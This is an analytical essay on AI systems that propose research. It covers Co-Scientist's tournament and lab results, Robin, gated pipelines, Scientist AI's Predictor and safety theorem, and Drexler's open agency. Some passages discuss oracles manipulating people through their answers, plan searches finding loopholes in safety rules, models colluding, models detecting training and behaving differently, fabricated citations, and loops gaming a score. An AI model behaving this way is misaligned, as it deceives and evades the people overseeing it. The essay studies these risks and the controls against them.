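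This is good evidence that the ratings carry some information about truth. But the experts who wrote the GPQA questions already knew the answers, and a model can often find them by recall and careful reasoning. Whether an untried drug kills leukaemia cells depends partly on facts that no text contains, so a judge that does well on GPQA may do much worse at rating drug hypotheses.

Gottweis and colleagues had no answers to check against for open research problems, so they tracked the Elo ratings the system gave its ideas. They took 203 research goals, mostly biomedical, and split the ideas from each run into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest. Both the best rating in a group and the average of its top ten rose over the course of a run, and they found no point at which the improvement stopped. They interpret this as a sign that more computing produces better ideas, but they also point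 out that Elo is the system's own score and has no independent check.

Another reason to be cautious about the rise in ratings is that the agents producing the later ideas are given a summary of what won and lost in earlier debates. If the judge tended to favor long causal chains or fashionable proteins, the later ideas would probably contain more of them, and their ratings would rise even if the ideas were no better. This resembles the problem of flattery when people approve ideas, except that the ideas are fitted to a language model's preferences before any person reads them.

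Seven biomedical researchers wrote 15 difficult goals and gave their best guess at a solution to each. The Co-Scientist team entered these guesses in tournaments alongside the system's ideas and answers from five other AI models. Co-Scientist's best ideas finished with higher ratings than the experts' guesses and the other models' answers. OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive while using far less computing.

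The result against the experts may not show that the system's ideas were better. A Gemini model judged text written by Gemini models against text written by people, and the researchers warn that the score may favour qualities that scientists don't care about. The judge's instructions also count detail in an idea's favour. A system that has revised a proposal through many rounds can supply more detail than a researcher who has written down a best guess, so it would win debates whether or not its underlying idea was better.

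### What experts thought of the ideas

For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts who had written the goals ranked four answers from most to least preferred, one each from Co-Scientist, Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental and OpenAI's o1. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. The experts also gave its ideas the highest average scores for novelty (3.64) and impact (3.09), on scales from 1 to 5.

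These numbers are less impressive than "most preferred" suggests. An expert who ranked the four answers at random would give each an average rank of 2.5. If there were no ties, the other three systems averaged about 2.55, so the preferred system led them by about a fifth of a place. With only 11 goals, chance alone would typically move an average rank by about a third of a place. The impact score is barely above the middle of its scale. Gottweis and colleagues call the ratings subjective and say that reliable conclusions would need larger studies. They also note that the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings, but a result this close to chance is only weak evidence of that.

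A second panel was much more enthusiastic. Six specialists in blood diseases and cancer, all from one institution, rated 78 of the system's drug proposals, each written as the opening page of an application to the US National Institutes of Health. They answered questions on 15 aspects of each proposal, including its significance, rigour and feasibility, and mostly agreed or strongly agreed that it was good. But another oncologist had already removed proposals that seemed clinically implausible, unlikely to lead to a treatment, or outside the panel's expertise. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain some of the high ratings.

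All these comparisons involve models from late 2024 and early 2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced. Newer models would probably improve Co-Scientist too, because its design doesn't depend on a particular model. The scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can propose, but judges that use newer models are also hard to check when the correct answers aren't known.

### What the experts picked and what worked

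The team then did three laboratory runs in which experts chose ideas from the system's output. The table shows how many of the chosen ideas worked.

| Run | Ideas the experts chose from | Ideas they picked | Picks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, drugs with or without earlier evidence | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia, drugs with no earlier evidence | A ranked list | 3 | 1 |
| Liver fibrosis, new treatment targets | 15 | 3 | 2 |

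In the first leukaemia run, the oncologists favoured drugs that act on several of the disease's pathways at once, particularly those involved in inflammation, metabolism and cell growth. They picked binimetinib, pacritinib, cerivastatin, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate. The first three reduced the viability of leukaemia cells. In one test, binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma, halved the cells' viability at a very low dose of 7 nanomolar.

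The oncologists chose two statins, cerivastatin and pravastatin, because statins might disrupt the metabolism of fast-dividing cells and the movement of material inside them. Only cerivastatin worked in the test. An expert who knew the mechanism well could justify both choices but couldn't use it to predict which drug would succeed.

For the second run, the team asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, and left out the outside genetic data it had used to filter candidates in its wider cancer search. The experts chose nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide, the top three candidates with no earlier laboratory or clinical data for the disease. KIRA6 inhibited three leukaemia cell lines. The dose that halved viability ranged from 13 nanomolar in the most sensitive line to 817 nanomolar in the least sensitive.

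"No earlier evidence" applies only to the drug, KIRA6. Other researchers had already explored the protein it blocks, IRE1α, as a target in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist's own review identified this work and rated the idea's novelty as moderate. The success is still interesting, but people could plausibly have thought of this treatment.

The liver study was harder because the system had to propose drug targets. Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue that can lead to liver failure. The researchers asked for hypotheses about how epigenetic changes, which switch genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence, contribute to it. Experts picked three of the fifteen top-ranked hypotheses, and the laboratory tested drugs against the three proteins in those hypotheses, using *organoids*, small pieces of human liver tissue grown from cells. Drugs against two of the three proteins significantly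 reduced scarring activity without poisoning the tissue. One of those drugs is already approved in the US for another disease.

Summaries sometimes omit the failures. Google Cloud's *Accelerating Scientific Breakthroughs with AI* (2026), a slide deck, lists the three liver targets and states that laboratory experiments validated the hypotheses. It describes the leukaemia predictions similarly. An estimate of how often the system is right also needs to count the two drugs that failed in the first run, the two that failed in the second, and the liver target that failed.

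Even the successful results are preliminary. The team calls its leukaemia experiments a viability checkpoint and kept the methods deliberately simple. A drug that kills cells in a dish may never reach a high enough concentration in a patient, or may harm other tissues. None of the drug proposals had been tested in the large randomised trials that regulators require before approving a drug for a new use.

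### A test where the scientists already knew the answer

Co-Scientist's last test was a question about cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside virus-like shells and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A research group had found out how the same cf-PICI comes to be in very different species of bacteria but hadn't yet published its answer. The group gave Co-Scientist a one-page background document and two earlier papers, and asked it to explain how this happens.

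The system's top-ranked suggestion was that cf-PICIs attach to the tails of many different viruses and so reach a wider range of bacteria, which the group had already found but not published. The system ranked four other ideas lower, including alternative ways into the cell and the influence of the environment. This is a cleaner test of the ranking than the drug runs because it is the only laboratory case in which someone knew the right idea before seeing the list.

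But this is a single case, and the question contained a large hint. One of the two papers supplied was a 2023 study. According to its title, these pieces of DNA only steal "bacteriophage tails to spread in nature" (a bacteriophage is a virus that infects bacteria). Anyone who read that paper would already suspect that the tails matter. The system added the idea that the tails come from many different viruses. This was a real step, and the group had needed experiments to establish it, but a good graduate student with the same two papers might have proposed it too.

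Google's announcement, *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025), presented the system as a way to increase the "clock speed" of discovery. The bacterial test fits that aim fairly well, since the system reached the hypothesis in two days, though its developers point out that it drew on decades of published research. The laboratory work needed to confirm the idea took no less time than before.

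### What has followed since

The published version of the Co-Scientist research appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, and Google DeepMind (2026) announced the system as a partner for forming hypotheses "in life sciences and beyond". A paper on Robin, FutureHouse's system, came out the same day. According to *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026), Robin's loop includes laboratory tests, whereas Co-Scientist mainly generates hypotheses for scientists to test afterwards.

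Other researchers are now using Co-Scientist for related questions. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026) describes how one of them, Filippo Menolascina, uses it to look for new drug combinations and to investigate why approved treatments such as resmetirom help only some patients. The second use produces explanations rather than a list of drugs, and these mainly help in deciding which experiment to run next. This account comes from the system's developer, so it is better evidence that scientists find the tool useful than that its top-ranked ideas are the best. The liver fibrosis study has also been published in full, in December 2025 according to Google Cloud.

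### What did the experts' choice add?

Co-Scientist's developers stress that people chose which ideas to test. It is natural to credit those people with some of the success, but it is hard to say how much they deserve, because the main text of the preprint reports no laboratory tests, for any of the three runs, of the ideas they rejected. How much a person can achieve by picking from a list also depends on how the list was made.

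There is some direct evidence that expert screening catches errors, even in proposals that are well supported by published evidence. Before the panel of six rated the 78 proposals, the screening oncologist rejected pamidronate, a bone-strengthening drug. Patients whose cancer had spread to their bones did better when they took it, so a system working from the literature could reasonably propose it as a cancer treatment. But the drug mainly prevents fractures and other skeletal complications, and the oncologist concluded that it wasn't acting on the cancer itself.

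Experts may also know things that the system can't look up. The system relies on open-access papers, so it can miss work behind a paywall, and scientists publish failed experiments less often than successful ones. An oncologist who remembers that a colleague quietly gave up on a drug five years ago can rule it out. Gottweis and colleagues list this lack of negative results among the system's limitations. It is probably the best reason to have a specialist read the list, even if the system reasoned better than the specialist.

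The case is weaker for the other things the experts did. In the first leukaemia run, they mainly preferred drugs that act on several pathways. They could have put that preference in the research goal, and the system would have ranked the drugs by it. In the second run, they took the highest-ranked drugs that met a simple test of novelty, which a literature search could largely have applied. In both runs, the experts seem to have contributed more by stating what they wanted than by judging which idea would work. That is still a contribution, but it can be made before the list exists, and a scientist who gives the system careful criteria may do more good than one who studies the final list of thirty.

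For liver fibrosis, the comparison that matters is between the AI's ideas and those that specialists would have had without it. The preprint compares organoids that received the suggested drugs with three other groups: untreated organoids, organoids that received only a substance that causes scarring, and organoids that received both that substance and a known inhibitor of it. These controls show that the drugs had an effect, but they can't show whether the liver specialists' own favourite targets would have done just as well. Testing that would have required another group of organoids, treated with drugs against targets that the specialists picked before they saw the AI's list.

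Measuring what the oncologists' selection added would require a different comparison group. The oncologists would pick five drugs from the list of thirty as before, someone else would draw five at random from the remaining twenty-five, and the laboratory would test all ten without knowing which were which. Since the team used simple, established cell tests, a few more drugs would probably have added little to the cost. Ten drugs are too few to reveal a modest difference, so the team would have to repeat this across several diseases or test all thirty each time. Testing all thirty would also show whether the drugs near the top of the list did better than those near the bottom, and so how far the oncologists could trust the ranking next time.

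## Can an AI that only answers questions guide research?

The systems described so far propose actions, and a person accepts or refuses them. An older idea is to build an AI that only supplies answers and leaves all action to people. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for what he called *tool AI*. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it for the driver to follow or ignore. He thought a far more capable system could work the same way.

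Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that route planning is a poor model for harder problems. Drivers know what they want from a route and can see whether they are getting it. A tool asked for a plan to cure a cancer would have to search an enormous number of plans and rank them by some criterion. A person reading the top-ranked plan could not foresee all its consequences, so a bad criterion would do much the same damage as it does in an agent.

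The same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined *oracle AI*, a system confined to answering questions, in *Thinking Inside the Box*. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Because people act on its answers, an oracle with a goal of its own could pursue it by choosing what to tell them. Even a goal that sounds harmless, such as keeping its predictions accurate over the long term, could give an oracle a reason to make the world more predictable.

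### A world model and an inference machine

The most developed modern version of the idea is Scientist AI, an alternative to general-purpose AI agents proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the work. The paper argues that agents are dangerous because they combine intelligence, goals and *affordances*, meaning the actions open to them. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals and be able to do nothing except compute probabilities.

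It has two parts. The *world model* generates theories that could explain the available data and gives more weight to those that are shorter and predict the data better. Among theories that fit the data equally well, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its weight, so a theory ten bits longer than another gets 1/1024 of the other's weight. The *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the weighted theories. It keeps no memory between questions.

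Suppose the director of our leukaemia laboratory asks whether a drug kills leukaemia cells by blocking a particular protein. A language model trained to imitate people tends to give the answer people would write. Scientist AI is meant to treat "a paper claimed that the drug blocks this protein" and "the drug blocks this protein" as separate statements, and to use the first as evidence about the second. It would weigh the possibility that the claim is true against other explanations for it, such as a contaminated sample or an author with shares in the drug's maker.

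Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to speed up research. It could also act as a *guardrail* that estimates the harm an AI agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Finally, it could help researchers study whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent AI, a question on which an untrusted agent might give deliberately misleading advice.

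### What the 2026 paper proves

The 2025 paper makes its case without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out part of that case mathematically, for one component, the *Predictor*, which answers the questions.

Its training would begin with a step called contextualization, in which software would rewrite every source as a statement that is either true or false. A newspaper story that a drug cures leukaemia would become "this newspaper reported on this date that the drug cures leukaemia", which is true even if the drug doesn't work. The software would treat only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts.

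Developers then train the Predictor towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and this fixed set of data. They also make it estimate whether each reported claim is true, because a claim's truth would help explain why people reported it. Ordinary code called the *Scaffold* withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it, rather than giving no answer, would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

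The central rule, *consequence-invariance*, is that nothing in training may reward a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. If a forecast leads our director to drop a project, developers may record that outcome as data for a later version, but they may not use it to adjust the current version or choose between saved versions. Training on people's approval breaks this rule because it rewards a system for how its answers affect readers.

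The theorem concerns *dangerous* Predictors, meaning those that would raise the odds of the specified harm above a limit set by the designers, even with the guardrail running. The authors sort all possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior, and show that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines. After training, the share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands can't be higher.

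The safety argument therefore depends on C and R being small, though the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either directly. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper argues that C is small because training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

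The first argument is weaker than the number makes it look, and the paper describes the figure as only illustrative. Mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that wrongly believed that a certain kind of flattery never hurts anyone could misjudge all 10,000 turns at once, and one false belief is much more likely than 10,000 separate errors. Training should penalise such a belief if the data contradict it, but the paper acknowledges in an appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much less rare if the harmful errors are of a common kind. It suggests searching for dangerous Predictors within a band, which could show that R is too large but could not prove that it is small.

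The theorem is also narrow, covering hidden goals in the Predictor but not deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing. It measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by the truth, so even the ideal Predictor would miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. This limitation matters for research because people run experiments where data are thin. According to the paper's abstract, the guarantees also do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system.

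### Choosing between two experiments

A system that only estimates probabilities can still help to choose experiments. The 2025 paper describes a cycle in which the AI weighs the theories that fit the data, suggests experiments that would tell them apart, and updates the weights when people have run one and entered the results. It favours experiments with a high *expected information gain*, the amount by which a result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. The standard formula is

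IG(e) = H(T) − Σₒ P(o | e) × H(T | o, e)

where e is the experiment, o is a possible outcome and T stands for the theories. H measures uncertainty in bits and equals −Σ p log₂ p over the theories' probabilities p. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula takes the uncertainty now and subtracts the average uncertainty that would remain afterwards.

Suppose our director has a drug that kills leukaemia cells, and there are two theories about why. Under theory A it blocks protein A, and under theory B it blocks protein B. The AI gives each a probability of 0.5, so H(T) is 1 bit.

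She could edit the cells so that the drug can't attach to protein A. The AI predicts that the edited cells have a 90% chance of surviving the drug if theory A is right and a 10% chance if theory B is right. Survival would raise the probability of theory A to 0.9, and death would lower it to 0.1. Either result leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits.

A cheaper test is to treat ordinary cells with a second drug that blocks protein A and see whether they die in the same way. The second drug also affects other proteins, so the result theory A predicts would appear 70% of the time if A is right and 30% if B is right. The expected gain is 0.12 bits. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because the second drug would have the same side effects each time.

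Which test is better depends on how the answer will be used. Suppose the director is considering a clinical trial that would gain $1 million if theory A is right and lose $800,000 if theory B is right. With no further evidence, the trial is worth $100,000 on average, so she would go ahead. If she edits the cells first, half the time the result will favour A, and the trial will then be worth $820,000. The other half of the time she will cancel the trial and lose nothing. The average is now $410,000, so the experiment adds $310,000 before its own cost is subtracted.

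| | Edit the cells | Use a second drug |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.53 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Cost | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Information per $10,000 | 0.09 bits | 0.20 bits |
| Value to the trial decision | $310,000 | $130,000 |
| Value minus cost | $250,000 | $124,000 |

The second drug gives more information for the money, but editing the cells is the better choice. If the director were going to run the trial whatever she learned, neither experiment would have any value for that decision, though each would still give just as much information.

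The AI supplies only the first row. It could forecast what gene editing will cost, but it can't decide whether the laboratory should pay for it. A person must also decide what counts as a gain from the trial, such as revenue, extra years of life for patients, or knowledge. Before any of this, someone had to choose to ask how this drug works. An AI told only to gain information would choose the experiment for which its theories' predictions differed most, even if nobody cared about the answer.

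With millions of possible experiments, nobody can work through the formula for each one. Bengio and colleagues would train one neural network to estimate information gain and another to suggest experiments, suggesting those with higher estimates more often. To make training data, the AI picks an experiment, picks a theory with probability proportional to its weight, and simulates an outcome as if that theory were true. It then divides the outcome's probability under that theory by its overall probability, and the logarithm of the result is one sample of the gain. In the cell-editing example, survival under theory A gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and death gives −2.32 bits. Theory A predicts survival 90% of the time, so these samples average 0.53 bits, as before.

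If the drug works through a third protein that no theory mentions, the calculation still gives 0.53 bits, and the director would run a well-designed experiment to decide between two wrong theories. The 2025 paper accepts that a search through possible theories can miss good ones, and proposes including at least every theory that human scientists have already put forward. That keeps the AI from overlooking known ideas, but a specialist who suspects a third protein would still need to say so.

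### "What should we study next?"

The director keeps control of the agenda as long as she asks questions like the one about the two proteins. But she may want to ask the broader question, "what should we study next?" The Predictor assigns probabilities to statements, so it can't answer this question directly, and someone has to translate it into statements first.

One translation is "the director will be glad in ten years that she chose this project", which the system scores for every project on a list. Used this way, the system closely resembles an approval-directed agent. Another is "this project will lead to an approved drug", which ranks projects by outcome. The top project might then be a trivial variation on an existing drug, because regulators are likely to approve it. Whoever picks the statement and lists the projects has made much of the decision. If software does both, the director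 is again approving an AI's proposals.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that asking the AI for plans could bring back the dangers of agents even though it has no reward to maximise, because picking the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward. If a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search may also find loopholes in them. They propose asking the question about a hypothetical world where the AI's output has no effect, and having a second copy of the AI check the result for harm. These measures target dangerous plans, but a safe plan can still commit a laboratory to ten years of work that its director would not have chosen.

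"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" describes how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, doing it, and reporting the result back. A laboratory that asked for the best experiment every Monday, ran it and entered the results on Friday would be doing nearly this. It would differ from a closed loop only if its staff were willing to refuse an experiment.

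In the 2026 design, the Scaffold does any planning. *AI Safety* (2026), which fits Scientist AI into a wider set of safety controls, describes a scaffold that receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, such as deploying a software patch, while the Predictor forecasts their consequences. This division is reasonable because engineers can read the Scaffold's code more easily than a neural network's weights. But the system as a whole then proposes actions, and the AI that only answers questions advises whoever approves them.

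### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a forecast can shape a research agenda. Suppose the Predictor estimates the chance that work on protein A will produce a drug within five years, and many laboratories will take up the work only if the estimate is above 50%. The chance is 60% if they take it up and 5% if they don't. A forecast of either 60% or 5% would be correct once published, because the laboratories would act on it.

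The 2026 paper states the condition for such a forecast as

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate that y is true given x, and "do(release q)" means supposing that the Scaffold publishes the number q. A forecast that meets the condition is still the Predictor's estimate after it has taken account of the forecast's own effects. As with protein A, there may be several. There may also be none. If laboratories avoid any protein with a forecast of 50% or more because they expect rivals to get there first, a forecast of 60% drives them away and a forecast of 5% draws them in, so both are wrong.

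Bengio and colleagues keep this problem out of training. The Predictor learns to answer questions about what would happen if a given forecast were published, each of which has a single answer. The Scaffold then chooses which forecast to publish. It must follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. If no forecast would stay accurate once published, it publishes one that comes close. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which studies oracles whose reports affect the outcome, also leaves the choice among several correct answers to the Scaffold.

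An audited rule is better than a hidden preference in a neural network. But with protein A, neither forecast is harmful, so a safety rule doesn't choose between them. A rule that did would determine whether a whole field works on the protein. An election is a simpler case, because most people would want a forecaster to stay silent rather than determine the winner.

The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This gives a single number, but for a world in which the laboratories are acting on something else. It seems better to ask how likely a drug is if twenty laboratories work on protein A, and how likely it is if none do. The answers, 60% and 5%, aren't recommendations about what to work on, and a funder can compare them with the answers for another protein. This works only when someone knows which decision the forecast will affect. It is harder for a broad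 question, such as whether a field is promising, because thousands of people may act on the answer in ways nobody has listed.

### Feasibility, cost and time

No computer can do exact Bayesian inference over every theory that can be written down. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system only has to approximate it, and that more computing makes the approximation better. They say that when errors might be large, the system should leave wide safety margins or decline to answer. This is a fair reply for a guardrail, where declining usually does little harm, but it is less satisfactory for a scientist, who may find that the system declines most often on the questions she most wants answered.

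Cost is harder to assess. The 2026 paper proposes rewriting an enormous amount of text and training a new model on it, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people. It claims that the rewriting loses no information, so a Predictor could in principle match a language model's abilities with the same data and computing, but it doesn't test this. The earlier paper suggests a cheaper approach for science, with a large Scientist AI training smaller ones that each know a single field. Someone would still have to build the large one first, unless training directly on one field's data turned out to be enough.

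A third objection is that agents will outperform AIs that only answer questions. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that a system allowed to choose its own data and experiments learns faster than one that waits for questions, and that businesses will prefer systems that act without waiting for a person. The 2026 paper replies that the whole system can search databases, run code and gather information, as long as the Scaffold does this under explicit rules and the Predictor isn't rewarded for the results. That may well close some of the gap, but it builds an agent around the Predictor, and the theorem doesn't cover that agent.

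The objection about time seems the most serious. Companies are already automating research with agents, and Scientist AI in its full form doesn't exist. The 2025 paper proposes adapting an existing language model in the short term to explain and estimate the risks of an agent's actions, while working in parallel on the long-term goal of training a Scientist AI from scratch. But the version that could be ready soon would be built on a model that imitates people, so it would lack the training on which the safety argument depends. The 2026 paper suggests starting some experiments from an existing model to gather evidence on whether the approach is safer and improves reasoning.

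### What exists so far

LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, released the safety case in July 2026. Its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but notes that the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The paper itself contains no experiments. It specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and it defers the design of a tool-using Scientist AI to later work.

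The experimental work that LawZero lists on its research page uses existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one particular sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could often identify the sentence with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because a model that can detect traces of its own training might behave differently during training. The experiments don't test whether a Predictor trained on contextualized data would be accurate or free of goals.

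The method for choosing experiments is better established. Statisticians were using expected information gain long before anyone proposed Scientist AI, and it needs only a set of theories and a probability for each outcome. Our director could get these from an ordinary language model today and check the probabilities against experiments her laboratory has already done. If results to which the model gave a 90% probability occurred only 60% of the time, she would know that its estimate of 0.53 bits was too high.

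## How is proposing research kept apart from carrying it out?

The 2026 version of Scientist AI divides the work inside one system, with a neural network making predictions and ordinary code doing the planning. Engineers can also divide it between systems, so that one AI writes a research plan and a different one carries it out. In 2023 Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed organising ambitious AI work this way and called the result an *open agency*.

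### The open agency model

Drexler starts with the *unitary agent*, the kind of AI that he thinks has dominated discussion of AI's dangers. It keeps its goals and plans inside itself, possibly in a form nobody can read, and acts on them. People have to guess its aims from its actions.

In an open agency, people prompt several models with a goal, and the models write many different plans. Other systems compare and criticise the plans, and people choose one. Separate agents then carry it out in small steps, with a schedule and a budget, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Most of the plans go unused, which hardly matters because the models can always write more.

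Suppose that in our leukaemia laboratory, three models write plans for studying a protein, two others look for flaws, and the director picks a plan. A robot then runs the first batch of cells with a fixed supply of materials and cannot order more. A planning model would have to request access to patient records in its written plan, where the models checking for flaws and the director could see the request.

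The separation is mainly meant to prevent an AI from following a secret plan. The planner can't act, and the agents that act have narrow tasks with limits on time and money, so they have little reason to gather resources for later. Plans must also be written down so that a different system can follow them. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. He expects the arrangement to tolerate faults, since a badly trained planner can do little harm if the critics or the director catch its bad plans.

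He recommends an open agency for tasks such as developing a drug, where human organisations already give planning, management and auditing to different people. A single agent is enough for playing chess or driving a car.

Some critics object that splitting up an AI either leaves every part too weak for hard problems or leaves one part strong enough to be dangerous by itself. Drexler replies that he never assumed weak parts. His framework describes roles, and one very capable model could fill all of them. He relies on the parts being independent, and thinks even very capable systems would find it hard to collude if people set them up properly.

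In today's research systems, critics seem more likely to make the same mistakes as the planner than to collude. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* that the agents in such systems often share one underlying model and the same sources, so they can reach a false consensus. A laboratory could use models from different companies as critics, but they were probably trained on much the same papers.

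### How Robin divides the work

FutureHouse's Robin is a good test of the idea because people did all of its laboratory work. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin coordinates three specialised agents. Crow searches the literature and writes short summaries, Falcon writes long reports, and Finch analyses experimental data.

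The researchers gave Robin the name of the disease. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared these in pairs and ranked first a test of *phagocytosis*, the process by which cells swallow and digest debris. In the eye, a layer of cells behind the retina clears away material shed by the light-sensing cells, and Robin proposed finding a drug that helps this layer do so.

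Crow then reviewed about 400 more papers, and Robin proposed thirty existing drugs. Falcon wrote a report on each, covering the case for it and its limitations, and the judge ranked the drugs. The researchers tested the top five. One of them, a laboratory chemical called Y-27632 that blocks the enzyme ROCK, made the cells swallow more.

Robin suggested a follow-up experiment to measure which genes the treated cells had switched on. The researchers ran it, and Finch found that a gene called ABCA1, which helps cells pump out fats, was about three times as active as before. Robin also used the first round's results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

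The version that *Nature* published in May 2026 adds a second drug, KL001, which nobody had proposed for this disease or given to people. The new work also includes tests on retinal cells taken directly from human tissue, according to FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025, updated May 2026).

These results are from cells, and Nature Asia notes that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. The idea was new but close to published work. Researchers had already suggested ROCK blockers for the "wet" form of the disease, and Robin's literature search had found a paper in which Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in retinal cells. In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's developers told The Scientist that the discovery was not a "move-37" moment.

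Rodriques and colleagues wrote that people executed the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven", which is a little too strong. People chose the disease, wrote the instructions that Finch needed to give reliable results, and influenced the ranking. Experts compared pairs of Robin's drug ideas, and the researchers had another model turn those choices into instructions for the judge that ranked them. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten ideas were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice what chance would give. The list therefore already reflected the experts' preferences, including any mistaken ones, when people took the top five.

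### Written gates and a closed loop

People could stop Robin at any time by not running an experiment. Other pipelines have set points where a person must agree. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system that helps a scientist write a paper and requires her approval at eight points: the scope, the literature, the method, the evidence, the claims, any decision to overrule an AI reviewer, each section of the text, and the final release.

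Every gate has written conditions that block work from passing, and a log records what happened. AI reviewers can recommend changes but can't approve anything. If an AI reviewer adds a comparison that the approved evidence doesn't support, the revision fails the gate and goes back to the scientist.

Jha and colleagues tested the part that handles citations. Under pressure to cover a topic fully, two commercial models invented up to 25% of their citations when working without the rules. With the rules, the same models invented none and marked the gaps that the researchers had planted in the evidence. This is good evidence for the rules but little evidence about the gates, because the benchmark didn't test whether a person at a gate would have caught the invented citations.

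Yao and colleagues extend the approach to experiments in their system, BLAZE. A person supplies the question, and a project moves to the next stage only after it passes a quality check or a person approves it. If objections remain unresolved, it goes back. The team has completed only three analyses, all computational, and says these don't show a general gain in reliability, efficiency or quality.

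AutoResearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, improves the training of a small language model without stopping for a person's approval between experiments. The person makes all their decisions before the loop starts. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, attribute the success of such systems to three conditions, which in AutoResearch are as follows: it edits a single file, each run lasts at most five minutes, and an automatic score measures how well the trained model predicts text.

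| Step | Robin | Paper Pilot | AutoResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | People name a disease, and the AI picks the mechanism and the test | The scientist approves the scope | A person sets the file, the time limit and the score |
| Proposing | AI | AI drafts, the scientist decides | AI |
| Choosing | An AI judge ranks, people test the top few | The scientist, at written gates | The score |
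| Carrying out | People | AI writes, using evidence the scientist has approved | AI |
| Judging the result | AI, with a human analysis as a check | The scientist, advised by AI reviewers | The score |

AutoResearch looks the least supervised, but the worst it is likely to do is easy to foresee. It may waste some computing time or find a trick that raises the score. Robin's proposals are much more varied, and a person has to think about each one before running it.

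### What checks the loops that do close

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 working systems, mostly for AI research, and recorded how far each one runs by itself. They counted nine as closed-loop, meaning that a system's results feed into its next step. A system can meet this standard even if a person steps in between. In 21 of the 24 systems, a person is involved at some point, though sometimes only to supply a topic.

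In seven of the nine systems, the next step depends on an internal signal, such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer's mark. One of the seven is The AI Scientist, which writes whole machine-learning papers. For another system, the developers claim a loop, but the material they released doesn't show how results feed into the next step. Only CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020 that uses no language model, chooses its next experiment based on a physical measurement.

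The survey also lists CAMEO among the systems that involve a person at each step, so the loop with the best outside check is one that people can interrupt. A related system, ChatBattery, synthesises a material in the laboratory only to confirm its final candidate, so the result comes too late to correct the earlier steps.

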